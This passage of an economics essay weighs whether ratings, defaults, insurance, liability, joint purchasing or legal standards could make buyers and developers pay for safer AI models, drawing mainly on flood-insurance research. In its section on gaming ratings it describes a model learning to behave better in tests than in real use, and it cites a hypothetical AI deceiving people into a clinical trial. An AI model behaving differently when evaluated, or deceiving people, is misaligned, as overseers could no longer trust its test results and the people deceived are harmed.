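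Insecure devices can also hurt strangers. In 2016 criminals took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers and used them to knock major websites offline, while most of the owners noticed nothing. Harm to strangers is closer to the harm from a misaligned AI system, and neither study was designed to measure what people would pay to prevent it.

The best evidence on labels that promise benefits to other people comes from coffee. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, put either a Fair Trade label or a meaningless one on the same coffees in an American supermarket chain. The Fair Trade label, which promises better terms for growers, raised sales by almost 10%. With that label on both coffees, sales of the more expensive one held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. Some shoppers will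 pay a few per cent more to help strangers, but a full safety premium would add 42% to the price.

In two food safety studies, the amount people would pay to avoid a danger to themselves did not rise in proportion to its size. Hayes and colleagues (1995), in *Valuing Food Safety in Experimental Auction Markets*, let people bid real money to swap an ordinary sandwich for one strictly screened for germs, and they had to eat the sandwich they ended up with. The average bid was about 70 cents a meal, and people bid similar amounts against germs that posed very different risks. Haninger and Hammitt (2011), in *Diminishing Willingness to Pay per Quality-Adjusted Life Year*, asked 2,858 Americans whether they would buy more expensive food to avoid illnesses of varying length and severity. They would pay more to avoid a worse illness, but the increase was much less than proportional.

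This matters for AI because the value of a safer model comes almost entirely from the severity of the catastrophe it could help prevent. If payments grew only with the square root of severity, buyers would pay 100 times as much to avoid a disaster 10,000 times worse than an ordinary failure. A developer might then earn little more from a label about catastrophic risk than from one promising fewer embarrassing mistakes.

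### What a rating would need

A rating doesn't have to be perfect to stop careful developers disappearing. Go back to the ten developers, five of them careful, and suppose that a tester now passes or fails each model. Buyers know how often the tester is right and pay accordingly. A developer gains from being careful only as far as care improves its chance of a pass:

reward for care = (careful model's chance of passing − careless model's chance) × extra that buyers pay for a pass.

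| Careful models that pass | Careless models that pass | Extra that buyers pay for a pass over a fail | Reward for care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| 90% | 20% | $71 | $49 |
| 80% | 30% | $51 | $25 |
| 90% | 70% | $31 | $6 |

Safety work costs $30 per subscriber, so the second rating would keep developers careful but the third would not. The last row shows the result if careless developers learn to pass.

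No existing rating comes with figures like these, because nobody knows how well a low cheating rate or a C+ predicts safety in the worst case. Buyers would also need the tester to estimate how much the risk differs between two models, or they couldn't tell whether a pass is worth $10 or $1,000. The estimate would have to cover ability as well as behaviour, apply to a specific model, and be revised whenever the developer updates that model.

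Developers could game a rating, and a large safety premium would give them more reason to. The simplest way is to train a model on the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, though a developer can still train on similar tasks. Volkswagen went further by programming its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run the pollution controls properly only during the test. American regulators announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Drivers had no reason to notice, because other people breathed the fumes.

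Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that lowered emissions during tests. An AI model might learn to behave better in tests without anyone at the company intending it, which would make fraud hard to prove. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to compare how a model behaves in tests and in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI could do that because it has records of how people use its models. An outside tester would need the same access, and probably also access to models that the developer uses only internally.

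Penalties would have to be large too. A developer that skips the safety work and still passes the test saves $300 million a year. If a tester has a one-in-ten chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $3 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. Volkswagen's deception cost it more than $30 billion, but in that case investigators could drive the same car again and measure its emissions.

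## What has made people protect themselves against disasters?

An accurate safety rating does little to help buyers who treat the danger as zero. American homeowners can look up their flood zone on a public map, yet many in the riskiest zones have no flood insurance. For half a century, economists, insurers and governments have tried to get more people to protect themselves, with methods ranging from changes in wording to new laws.

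The effects are easiest to compare in percentage points. If a new form raises the share of people who insure from 50% to 60%, its effect is 10 points. But a 10-point effect in a questionnaire, where nobody pays, counts for less than the same effect among people insuring their own houses. It also matters whether those people still have the insurance a few years later.

### A 1% risk or a 26% risk?

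Officials usually state flood risk one year at a time. A house on what they call a 100-year flood plain has a 1% chance of flooding each year, which sounds small. But the owner may stay for decades, and

chance of at least one flood = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years.

Over the 30 years of a typical mortgage, the chance is 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

Broad bracketing means stating the total risk over many years. People could work this out from the yearly figure, but few do, and those who guess usually guess too low. If people ignore any probability below some threshold, a 26% risk over 30 years may be high enough to get their attention when a 1% risk each year is not.

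Chaudhry and colleagues tested this in six online experiments. In the first, participants started each round with $95 and could either give up 45 cents or take a 1% chance of losing $45. Some read that the chance of loss was 1% in one round, and others that it was 26% over 30 rounds. To keep costs down, only about one participant in 100 played for real money, and a public lottery draw decided which.

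In the first round, 58% of people who saw the yearly risk of 1% paid the 45 cents for protection. The share was 12 points higher among those who saw the 30-year risk of 26%. When the researchers presented the same choice as flood insurance for a house, the difference was 15 points. In another version, nearly tripling the price cut purchases by about 10 points, but showing the 30-year risk raised them by about 13. More people bought the expensive insurance after seeing the 30-year risk than bought the cheap insurance after seeing the yearly one.

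A further experiment varied the number of years:

| Period | Stated chance of at least one flood | Share who insured in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 56% |
| 5 years | 5% | 70% |
| 10 years | 10% | 72% |
| 30 years | 26% | 73% |
| 200 years | 87% | 72% |

A five-year period produced most of the gain, and longer periods added almost nothing, even though the stated chance kept growing. People seem to notice that an 87% chance over 200 years is a smaller danger than it sounds. In the last experiment, raising the stated chance from 1% to 87% increased purchases by about 34 points when the period was ten years, but by only about 17 points when it was 200 years.

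The gap between the two groups stayed about the same size over 15 rounds, although earlier research on repeated choices suggested that the effect would fade as people saw their results. But all 15 simulated years passed in one sitting, so the experiments can't show whether a homeowner would remember the 30-year figure when a real policy comes up for renewal. Some participants who saw the five-year figure dropped their insurance in round six, as if five years without a flood meant they were no longer at risk.

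Showing people their 30-year flood risk increased insurance uptake least among those who live in flood-prone areas. In a sample from 12 flood-prone American counties, 72% of participants insured after seeing only the yearly risk, and showing the 30-year risk raised uptake by 6 percentage points. Among participants who saw a simulated flood in round four, that increase disappeared in the next round.

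Broad bracketing may mislead people into reading the 30-year risk of 26% as the yearly risk. To check, the researchers showed some residents of the flood-prone counties both figures. Across all the rounds, these residents bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than people who saw only the yearly figure and 2 points less often than people who saw only the 30-year figure. So misreading probably explains part of the effect, but people also find the longer view useful.

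Broad bracketing is also less effective when the danger is rarer. A 0.1% yearly risk is still only about 1% over ten years. Fewer than 40% of participants insured against a risk stated that way, compared with more than 55% for a 10% risk over ten years. A 0.1% yearly risk reaches a more striking 18% only over 200 years, which is longer than people plan for.

Nobody had tested the method on real insurance sales when Chaudhry and colleagues wrote, and nudges (small changes in wording or presentation) often have smaller effects in practice than in experiments. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared published academic trials of nudges with all the trials run by two large American teams that advise governments. The average effect was 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 in the teams' trials. Much of the difference arose because journals tend to publish trials that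 find an effect.

### Comparisons and vivid descriptions

Another way to make a small probability meaningful is to compare it with other risks. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and tested whether they could tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one. People needed a lot of context to do this. It helped most to see other scenarios on the same probability scale, because people could then compare the plant with dangers they already had a feeling about.

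This suggests that an accurate number on its own is a poor way to describe a small risk. But the experiments tested people's judgment, and nobody had to spend money on the safer plant.

In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) varied how insurance described the loss it covered. People said they would pay more to insure against a hospital stay for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although the second policy covers everything the first one does. They would also pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than against all causes of death. A named cause brings examples to mind, which makes the loss seem more likely.

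These choices were hypothetical, though the researchers also gave examples from real insurance markets. Vivid wording may sell more policies, but the people it persuades are no better at judging the risk and would mistakenly pay extra for the narrower policy.

### Flood scores for house hunters

People shopping for a house can avoid a flood risk by choosing another house. *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial by the American property website Redfin that tested whether they would. In late 2020, Redfin randomly divided 17.5 million users into two groups. One group saw a flood score from 1 to 10 for every house, along with its chance of flooding over 30 years. The other saw the same pages without this information. Users didn't know they were in an experiment, and sellers couldn't see the scores.

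The information was easy to miss because it appeared about two-thirds of the way down the page, and users couldn't filter their searches by it. It still changed what some of them did. Among people who had been looking at high-risk houses, the average flood risk of the houses they viewed was 12% lower after two months. The houses they bid on had flood scores about 57% lower than those bid on by similar users without the information, though this figure comes from the much smaller group who used Redfin's own estate agents. They accepted neighbourhoods that were worse for walking and cycling, but didn't choose smaller houses.

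Most people shopping for a house did not react to the scores. Users who had been looking at safer houses hardly changed their searches, and Redfin's own report found no significant change in the risk of the houses they bid on. The scores also had no significant effect on whether people toured a house, made an offer or bought one through Redfin. Income, local politics and a recent flood in the user's county made no detectable difference to the response.

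The scores also affected house prices. By chance, some houses had more viewers who could see the score than others. Fairweather and colleagues estimate that a high-risk house sold for $7,000 (1.7%) less if all the Redfin users in the trial who viewed it could see its score. Those users made up only about 8% of the housing market, and the researchers calculate that the discount would be about $85,000 if every buyer had the information.

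That last figure is a guess, because it assumes that the other 92% of buyers would react in the same way and that their reactions would add up. It also looks high. The average federal flood insurance claim was about $66,000 between 2016 and 2022, so a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding would have about $20,000 of expected damage over 30 years. A discount of $85,000 would match the expected damage only if the yearly chance were above 4%.

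The trial is still some of the best evidence on any of these methods, because it was randomised, enormous and about real houses. But it has weaknesses. Metcalfe (2024) registered it publicly, also under the title *Expecting Climate Change*, more than three years after it ended. That was too late to stop researchers from choosing which results to emphasise after seeing the data. The paper's lead author also works for Redfin.

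Homeowners may respond very differently from buyers. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which Lynn Conell-Price and Philip Mulder told homeowners the true flood risk of their own homes. Those who had underestimated the risk did not change their minds. An owner who believes a bad score has to accept that the house is worth less, whereas a buyer can choose another one.

Sellers also have an obvious reason to dislike the scores. Several other property websites adopted them after the trial, but Zillow, the largest in the United States, removed them from its listings in late 2025 after estate agents complained.

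### Making people refuse protection

A default is what a customer gets by doing nothing. People usually have to ask for flood insurance, but an insurer can instead include it and let customers remove it. The price and the options stay the same.

In *Default options and insurance demand*, Robinson, Botzen and colleagues (2021) asked 1,187 Dutch and British homeowners to imagine that they had just bought a house with a 1-in-1,250 yearly chance of flooding. Flood cover cost €64 a year, or the equivalent in pounds, which equalled the expected loss. Half decided whether to add it to a policy against fire and burglary, while the rest decided whether to remove it from a policy that already included it.

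In the Netherlands, where almost nobody has flood insurance, the opt-out version raised the share who chose flood cover by 17 to 18 percentage points. The researchers attribute about a third of this to two changes in how people saw the decision. People who had to remove the cover expected to feel more regret if they were flooded without it, and they were less likely to think €64 was too expensive.

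In the United Kingdom, the default had no overall effect. One reason may be that 83% of the British homeowners took the cover, which left few people to persuade. Experience may also have mattered, since fewer of those who had been flooded chose insurance in the opt-out version than in the opt-in version. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people with firm opinions resent a choice that someone seems to have made for them. But only about 50 people in the British sample had been flooded, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

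All of those choices were hypothetical. A better test comes from an American insurer that sold a $35 yearly addition to its flood policies. The addition paid up to $10,000 towards rebuilding with water-resistant materials after flood damage. *Encouraging resiliency through autoenrollment in supplemental flood insurance coverage* (Conell-Price, Kousky and Kunreuther, 2022) reports that including it by default raised purchases from 12% to 32%.

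The insurer set the default by where customers lived and when they applied, not at random (Conell-Price, 2021, *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage*). The study used sales from the year before the change to allow for differences between regions. Purchases jumped when the default changed, which makes other explanations unlikely. An earlier estimate was slightly higher, at 35%.

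The 20-point effect is large for a change that costs almost nothing, but 68% of customers still removed the addition. These customers had already decided to buy flood insurance, so they were more worried about floods than most people. The study covered new applications, so it didn't measure how many customers kept the addition in later years.

Defaults can have much larger effects when people have no strong opinion. Johnson and colleagues report that New Jersey and Pennsylvania both began to offer drivers a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue after an accident. In New Jersey, the cheaper policy was the default, and about 20% of drivers paid extra for the full right to sue. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and about 75% kept it. The two states differ in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

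The evidence on whether defaults work, and for how long, is mixed. Car insurance renews automatically, so a driver who does nothing keeps the same policy for years. But Robinson and colleagues cite a health insurance experiment in which people had to choose again each round and the effect of the default faded. They also cite a study in which a default for offsetting carbon emissions had no effect on environmental economists at a conference.

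A default can also sign people up for insurance they don't need. A family on a hill gets little from flood insurance, but may pay for it for years because nobody thought to remove it. Robinson and colleagues suggest "smart defaults", in which the insurer would use facts such as a house's elevation and distance from a river to decide whether to include flood cover.

### Longer contracts, bundles and later bills

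Homeowners who renew their insurance every year have a chance to drop it each time. A five-year policy would remove four of those chances. Kunreuther and Pauly list multi-year insurance among their remedies, along with rebates and long-term loans.

Longer policies might help because many people let their federal flood insurance lapse. At the rate people dropped new policies bought in 2001, the average buyer was insured for just under three of the first five years. Five-year policies would therefore provide more total protection even if 40% of those buyers refused to commit for that long. Some of the lapses happened because people moved house, so the advantage would be smaller if five-year policies also ended when the buyer moved.

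Howard Kunreuther and Erwann Michel-Kerjan tested a short version of this idea in an experiment they published in 2015. When people could insure for either one period or two at a fixed price, most buyers preferred two, and offering the longer policy raised the total number who insured. But insuring for two rounds of an experiment is very different from paying premiums for five years. A real insurer would also have to promise a price in advance without knowing how many storms would come.

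When disaster cover is bundled into ordinary insurance, people don't have to decide separately whether to buy it. Private insurers in the United Kingdom have included flood cover in ordinary home insurance since the 1960s, and about 95% of British homeowners have it. Ordinary Dutch policies exclude floods, and only about 2% of the Dutch homeowners Robinson and colleagues surveyed had flood cover. In the same survey, only 39% of British homeowners said they had flood insurance, so more than half of those covered may not know they are.

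British mortgage lenders also require flood cover, so it is hard to tell how much bundling achieves by itself. Laboratory experiments, most of them on students, have given mixed results. But the British figures show that people can have protection for decades without ever thinking about the risk.

The largest effect in any of the randomised trials came from changing when people paid. Lorenzo Casaburi and Jack Willis, in *Time versus State in Insurance* (2018), worked with a Kenyan company that buys sugar cane from small farmers. The company offered the farmers insurance against a poor harvest, on terms that the researchers assigned at random:

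| When the farmer paid | Share who bought |
|---|---|
| At the start, full price | 5% |
| At the start, 30% discount | 6% |
| At harvest, full price | 72% |

A large discount barely changed how many farmers bought insurance, but letting them pay the premium later raised purchases by 67 percentage points. The company deducted the premium from what it paid farmers for their crop.

Letting farmers pay for insurance at harvest avoids several problems. Poor farmers often have little cash during the growing season. People also dislike giving up money today, and in a smaller experiment, delaying payment by a month raised the share of farmers who bought insurance from 5% to 21%. Farmers who pay at the start also have to trust the company to be there months later, and they risk much more than those who pay at harvest if it breaks its promise.

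This is strong evidence, because the farmers really bought the insurance, but the circumstances were unusual. The company could collect the premium only because it was buying the crop, and farmers could avoid paying by selling to someone else. A bad harvest is also a more familiar danger than a once-in-a-century flood. The experiment did not show whether farmers would keep signing up year after year.

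The same principle could help with expensive precautions. A homeowner who won't spend $10,000 on storm shutters that prevent an average of $1,000 of damage a year could instead pay about $800 a year on a 20-year loan at 5% interest. If an insurer cut the annual premium by $1,000 to reflect the lower risk, the homeowner would save about $200 in the first year without having to think about hurricanes. Kunreuther and Pauly recommend long-term loans for this reason, but this is a proposal, not a trial result.

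### Requiring people to insure

The American government tried subsidies before compulsion to get homeowners to buy flood insurance. When the federal flood insurance programme began in 1968, it gave large discounts to owners of existing houses in dangerous areas. Relatively few homeowners bought a policy in the first five years, according to Kunreuther (2018) in *Reauthorizing the National Flood Insurance Program*. In 1973 Congress made flood insurance compulsory for some of them. The rule now covers properties in officially mapped high-risk zones whose owners have a mortgage from a federally backed or regulated lender.

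Lenders have to enforce the rule. If a borrower's insurance lapses, the lender must buy a policy and send the borrower the bill. Regulators can fine lenders that repeatedly fail to do this, and in 2012 Congress raised the fine from $350 to $2,000 per violation.

Enforcement was weak for a long time. After a flood in Vermont in 1998, federal officials found that 84% of the affected homeowners in high-risk zones were uninsured, and that 45% of the uninsured were legally required to have a policy. In 2006, Lloyd Dixon and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, estimated that 75–80% of homes nationwide that were subject to the requirement had flood insurance, compared with about 20% of other homes in the same zones.

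That difference of 55 to 60 points is several times the effect of any change in wording. Other differences between people with and without a mortgage may explain some of it, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. For example, owners who have paid off their houses are often older and may have more savings to cover a loss.

The rule's main weakness is that it misses many people. *Moving the Needle on Closing the Flood Insurance Gap* (Kousky, Lingle and colleagues, 2019) reports that fewer than 25% of the buildings flooded by Hurricanes Harvey, Sandy and Irma had flood insurance. Bradt and colleagues put the figure at about 20% for New York City households flooded by Sandy. Many flooded buildings are outside the mapped zones. The group that produced Redfin's flood scores finds about 1.7 times as many properties with a 1% yearly flood risk as the official maps show. If this is right, the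 rule leaves out roughly four in ten properties at that level of risk, not counting those it leaves out because they have no mortgage.

Legal requirements to buy insurance haven't stopped the number of policies from falling, either. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance news site, reports that the federal programme had 5.7 million policies at its peak in 2009 and fewer than 4.7 million in December 2025. Private insurers have taken over some of the business. Prices have also risen for many owners since the government began basing each property's price on its own risk, and those who aren't required to have a policy can drop it.

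California chose a weaker rule for earthquakes. Since 1985, home insurers there have had to offer earthquake cover, but homeowners don't have to buy it and mortgage lenders don't ask for it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events* reports that in counties affected by the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake, 22% of homes had earthquake insurance just before it struck and 37% had it four years later. It also reports that by about 2015, after two decades without a severe earthquake, only 10% of homeowners in the state's earthquake zones were insured.

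This looks like the familiar rise and fall in demand after a disaster, which mailed offers did not prevent. But the insurance had also become worse. After an earthquake in 1994, many private insurers stopped selling new policies, and the state set up its own insurer, which charged more in many areas and raised the deductible from 10% to 15%. The owner of a house insured for $200,000 now had to pay for the first $30,000 of any damage, more than a typical wooden house is likely to suffer.

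France has gone furthest in requiring disaster cover. Since 1982, French law has required every policy that insures a building against ordinary damage to cover natural disasters too. Customers can't remove this cover, and they all pay the same percentage on top of their premium, whatever their risk. The rate for homes rose from 12% to 20% in 2025. A state-owned company with an unlimited government guarantee insures the insurers against the largest losses. Almost every household in mainland France has home insurance, and therefore disaster cover.

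The scheme still depends on people buying the ordinary policy. In France's overseas territories, where hurricanes are a serious threat, only about half of households have home insurance, and the rest have no disaster cover.

A flat price also gives owners no reason to reduce the risk. Someone who builds beside a river pays the same rate as someone on a hill, so France has to rely on planning rules to keep people out of dangerous places. Insurance Thought Leadership criticizes Florida for a similar problem, because a state insurer sold cheap policies in the areas most exposed to hurricanes and so encouraged people to live there. Requiring insurance is a very good way to get people insured, but making houses safer also takes prices that reflect risk, or building rules.

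### How the methods compare

The light methods moved purchases by up to about 20 points, except where people hardly cared which option they got. Several of the stronger methods moved them by more than 50. The stronger methods changed how often people had to decide to spend money right away to guard against something that would probably never happen. They didn't make people better at thinking about small probabilities. Many British homeowners don't know they have flood insurance, and the Kenyan farmers faced the same odds whether they paid early or late.

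Light methods are still quicker to introduce. A website can add a flood score in weeks, while a mortgage rule requires legislation, a flood map and enforcement against lenders that ignore it. Light methods also leave people free to decline, which matters if the experts have misjudged the risk.

The table ranks the methods by effect size, although the figures are not strictly comparable. Evidence is strongest (A) when researchers randomly assigned people who were making real choices. It is moderate (B) when the choices were real but the groups may have differed, or when the assignment was random but few people had money at stake. It is weakest (C) when the choices were hypothetical or nobody has tested the method in a market.

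| Method | Effect | How long it lasted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster cover inside every home policy (France, United Kingdom) | About 95% of homeowners or more have cover | Decades | B |
| Payment at harvest (Casaburi and Willis) | 5% to 72% | One sign-up | A |
| Mortgage rule (Dixon and colleagues) | About 20% to 75–80% | Decades, with gaps in enforcement | B |
| Opt-out default, real purchases (Conell-Price and colleagues) | 12% to 32% | Unknown after purchase | B |
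| Opt-out default, imaginary purchases (Robinson and colleagues) | 17–18 points in the Netherlands, none in the United Kingdom | One decision | C |
| Broad bracketing (Chaudhry and colleagues) | 6–17 points | 15 rounds in one sitting | B |
| Flood scores on listings (Fairweather and colleagues) | 12% less risk in houses viewed, but only among people viewing high-risk ones | At least two months | A |
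| Duty to offer cover (California) | No lasting rise, with 10% insured by about 2015 | – | B |
| Policies lasting several years | Higher demand in one experiment, size in a real market unknown | Two rounds | C |
| Comparisons and vivid wording (Kunreuther and colleagues, Johnson and colleagues) | Changed judgments and stated prices, effect on purchases unknown | One decision | C |

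## Which of these methods could work for choosing an AI model?

Homeowners who ignore a 1% yearly flood risk are usually making a mistake that costs them money, and clearer wording or a default can correct it. A selfish chatbot subscriber who ignores the risk of an AI catastrophe isn't making that mistake, because switching to a safer model is worth less than a cent to any one person. Methods that show people their own interest can therefore do little. Making the choice for many people at once is more likely to work, provided that whoever chooses has a reason to choose well.

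### A 3% risk over 30 years

Broad bracketing is the easiest method to copy. It would restate model B's 0.1% yearly risk as about 3% over 30 years (1 − 0.999^30), and model A's 0.2% as about 6%. A 3% risk may be just high enough to get people's attention, although broad bracketing worked less well in the flood experiments when the danger was this rare.

The 30-year figure is also much shakier than the one for floods. Flood maps draw on decades of river records, while nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The sum also assumes that the risk stays the same every year, which is roughly true of a river. Each new generation of AI models may be more dangerous because it is more capable, or less dangerous because its makers have learned to control it. Small changes in these assumptions give very different totals:

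| Yearly risk | Risk over 30 years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% at first, then falling by a tenth each year | 1% |
| 0.1% at first, then rising by a tenth each year | 15% |

Experts could defend any of these rows, so a seller or a campaigner could pick whichever total suited them. Comparisons with familiar dangers would help people judge whether 3% is a lot, but these comparisons also require a yearly figure that experts accept.

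Even an accurate total would mislead a buyer. Flood insurance covers the damage behind the 26% figure, but one subscriber's choice of AI model barely changes the risk of catastrophe. When one of ten million subscribers moves from A to B, the yearly chance of catastrophe falls by 1 in 10 billion, or about 3 in a billion over 30 years. Printing "3%" beside a subscription would suggest that the buyer can do something about all of that risk. A label that didn't mislead would give the fall in risk if everybody switched, which is a better argument for a common rule than for an individual purchase.

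Few developers would want to display such a figure. An app store or cloud marketplace that earns a commission on every model has less to lose from showing a bad score, and could list safety scores the way property websites showed flood scores. The scores would help companies most if companies could filter models by score, because they could then exclude all badly rated models at once instead of checking each one. But Zillow dropped its flood scores after estate agents complained, and AI developers could put similar pressure on a marketplace.

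### The model that comes preselected

Many people never pick an AI model. They use the assistant on their phone, the writing tool in their office software or the model their cloud service suggests. Some companies use a model router, software that sends each request to one of several models.

Defaults work best when people don't care much which option they get, and few people have strong feelings about a one-in-a-thousand risk. Suppose all ten million subscribers use A because it came with their phones. If phone makers preselect B instead, at the same price, and 80% of users keep it, the yearly risk falls from 0.2% to 0.12% without users having to consider probabilities.

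But companies have other reasons for choosing a default. A company that builds its own model will usually preselect it, and other companies can sell the default position. Court documents in the US antitrust case against Google show that it paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Companies that run routers compete largely on cost, so they have a reason to send an easy task to the cheapest model that can do it.

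A very large company has a selfish reason to preselect the safer model. Suppose a phone maker is worth $3 trillion and its default decides which model a tenth of the market uses. Preselecting B would cut the yearly risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would wipe out the company, that reduction is worth $300 million a year to its shareholders, as much as B's maker spends on safety. But a developer that paid as much to be the default as Google did for search would offer nearly 70 times that amount.

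Defaults inside an organisation look more promising, because an IT department chooses for thousands of staff and doesn't auction the default spot. It could also use a version of the "smart defaults" that researchers suggest for flood insurance. Staff who want a document summarised would get a cheap model, while an agent that can delete files or move money would run on the model with the best safety record. The employer would pay extra only where the AI could do real damage, though it would still mainly consider damage to itself.

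Long contracts and delayed payment don't work well for choosing an AI model. A five-year contract would commit a customer to a developer that will replace its model many times in that period and could cut its safety work once the customer has signed. Delaying payment would change little, because most chatbot subscribers already pay monthly.

### Safety in every plan

Selling safety as an optional extra makes little sense for catastrophic AI risk. If a developer sold a cheap plan without the safety work, customers on that plan would endanger the people who had paid for the plan that included it. Optional flood cover makes sense because it protects only the owner who buys it.

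The alternative is to build safety into every plan, so that nobody has to decide whether it is worth buying. B's safety work costs $300 million a year, or $2.50 a month for each of ten million subscribers, so B would cost $22.50 a month.

However, customers could still switch to A, which costs $20. The studies of OpenRouter give very different estimates of how many would. By the highest estimate, B's maker would lose about 12% of its business if it raised its price by 12.5%, and its revenue would fall slightly. By the lowest estimate, it would lose less than 1% of its business, and the extra revenue would pay for nearly all of the safety work.

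British insurers don't face this problem with flood cover, because their rivals include it too and mortgage lenders insist on it. A single AI developer can't create those conditions. If all developers agreed to add the same safety work and raise their prices together, competition authorities might treat them as a cartel.

Bundling also hides what people are paying for. Customers who don't know about the safety work won't notice if the developer cuts it, so somebody else has to check.

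### Courts and insurers

In principle, lawsuits by the people it harms could give a developer a reason to be careful, even though its customers don't give it one. This incentive fails for a large enough disaster because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose A's maker has $100 billion to lose. A 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected loss of $2 billion a year to society but only $200 million to the company, because bankruptcy caps its losses at $100 billion. Halving the risk would save the company $100 million but cost $300 million. The safety work would pay for itself only if the company had at least $300 billion to lose.

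Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe in advance, through lawsuits over smaller harms. In the example of the AI system that deceives people into joining a clinical trial, the damages could include some or all of the $2 billion expected loss as well as the $10 million of visible harm. That would give developers a strong reason to prevent warning signs and their causes. But a court would have to decide on a probability of catastrophe, and the two sides' experts would disagree about it.

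Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer can inspect a developer's precautions and charge less if they are good, so the developer pays for a rare danger every year. But if cover is capped too low, the discount won't justify the cost of the precautions. With a $10 billion cap, a fair premium would be $20 million a year for A's maker and $10 million for B's, so B's maker would save $10 million by spending $300 million.

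Insurers have recently been moving away from covering AI risk. For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't exclude them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most or all of the kinds of AI failure seen so far. But in 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, added three optional AI exclusions to its general liability forms.

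Verisk's exclusions apply to "generative" AI, which Verisk defines as any system that learns from data and can create content such as text, images or code (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The exclusions therefore apply to every chatbot, safe or not. When Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* appeared in July 2026, nobody yet knew how many insurers would use them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the article, expected most types of policy to gain some AI exclusion, but thought some insurers would cover the risk for an extra premium instead.

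Insurers could influence which AI model a company chooses, whether they exclude AI risk or cover it. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes an exclusion for claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". A company with that policy has to pay for its own AI accidents, which gives it some reason to prefer a reliable model. An insurer that covered the risk could go further and offer a discount for using a safer model. But insurers use past claims to decide what to charge, and McMullin notes that most AI lawsuits so far have been about matters like copyright, privacy and discrimination. Those cases don't help insurers price the risk of losing control of an AI system.

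*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes several ways to cover losses too big for one insurer. In one, the developers of the most capable models would jointly own a non-profit insurer that covers them all. Ten developers with $100 billion each could cover a $1 trillion loss only if they used everything they had. The insurer would have to charge each member according to its risk. If the members shared all losses equally, one that spent $300 million to remove $1 billion of expected loss would get back only $100 million, a tenth of the benefit.

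Developers could also issue catastrophe bonds, which pay investors a high return but lose their value if a named disaster happens. Financial markets hold far more money than insurers do. But investors know much less than developers about how dangerous the models are, and finding out is expensive.

The paper's other suggestions come from nuclear power. Under strict liability, a developer would have to pay for certain catastrophic harms whether or not it had been careless, so insurers would focus on the technology rather than legal arguments. If the damage bankrupted the developer, the rest of the industry would pay the remainder. American nuclear plants already back one another this way, but the roughly $16 billion they can pay together would cover less than 2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

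### Buying together

Large customers could agree on one safety standard and refuse to buy any model that fails it. Companies already set conditions for their AI suppliers, mostly to protect themselves. If they acted as a group, each company would know that the others were bearing the cost too, so the standard could include tests that mainly protect people outside the group.

A group like this could change a model for everybody. Suppose that half of a $240 yearly subscription is profit. The supplier then earns $300 million a year from customers who hold a quarter of the ten million subscriptions, which is exactly what the safety work costs. If those customers threaten to leave together for a developer that meets the standard, their supplier does at least as well by doing the work as by losing them, even if they pay no premium. The other three-quarters of subscribers get the safer model too,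 unless the developer runs two versions.

Governments are well placed to start, because they are large customers and can set rules for what their own departments buy. In 1993 President Bill Clinton ordered American federal agencies to buy computers that met Energy Star, a voluntary standard for low power use, and most new computers soon met it. But manufacturers could meet the standard cheaply, and anyone with a meter could check the result.

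A public buyer may also want less caution. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping its safeguards against misuse, and officials could use the same buying power to discourage protection from misalignment if they found that protection inconvenient.

Private groups are harder to hold together because each member could save money by leaving and buying the cheaper model while the others kept up the pressure. Competitors would also need legal advice before agreeing on what not to buy.

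### Minimum standards

A legal minimum for safety works like compulsory flood insurance, except that it binds the seller instead of the buyer. If every model had to be as safe as B, each of the ten million subscribers would pay about $30 more a year, society would avoid an expected $1 billion of damage, and no developer would lose customers by being careful.

As of 6 December 2026, the United States has no such federal law. Instead, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January. The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company will also hire its own auditor, and an auditor who depends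 on a client for work has a reason to be lenient.

Three proposals in Congress would go further. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe how they differ:

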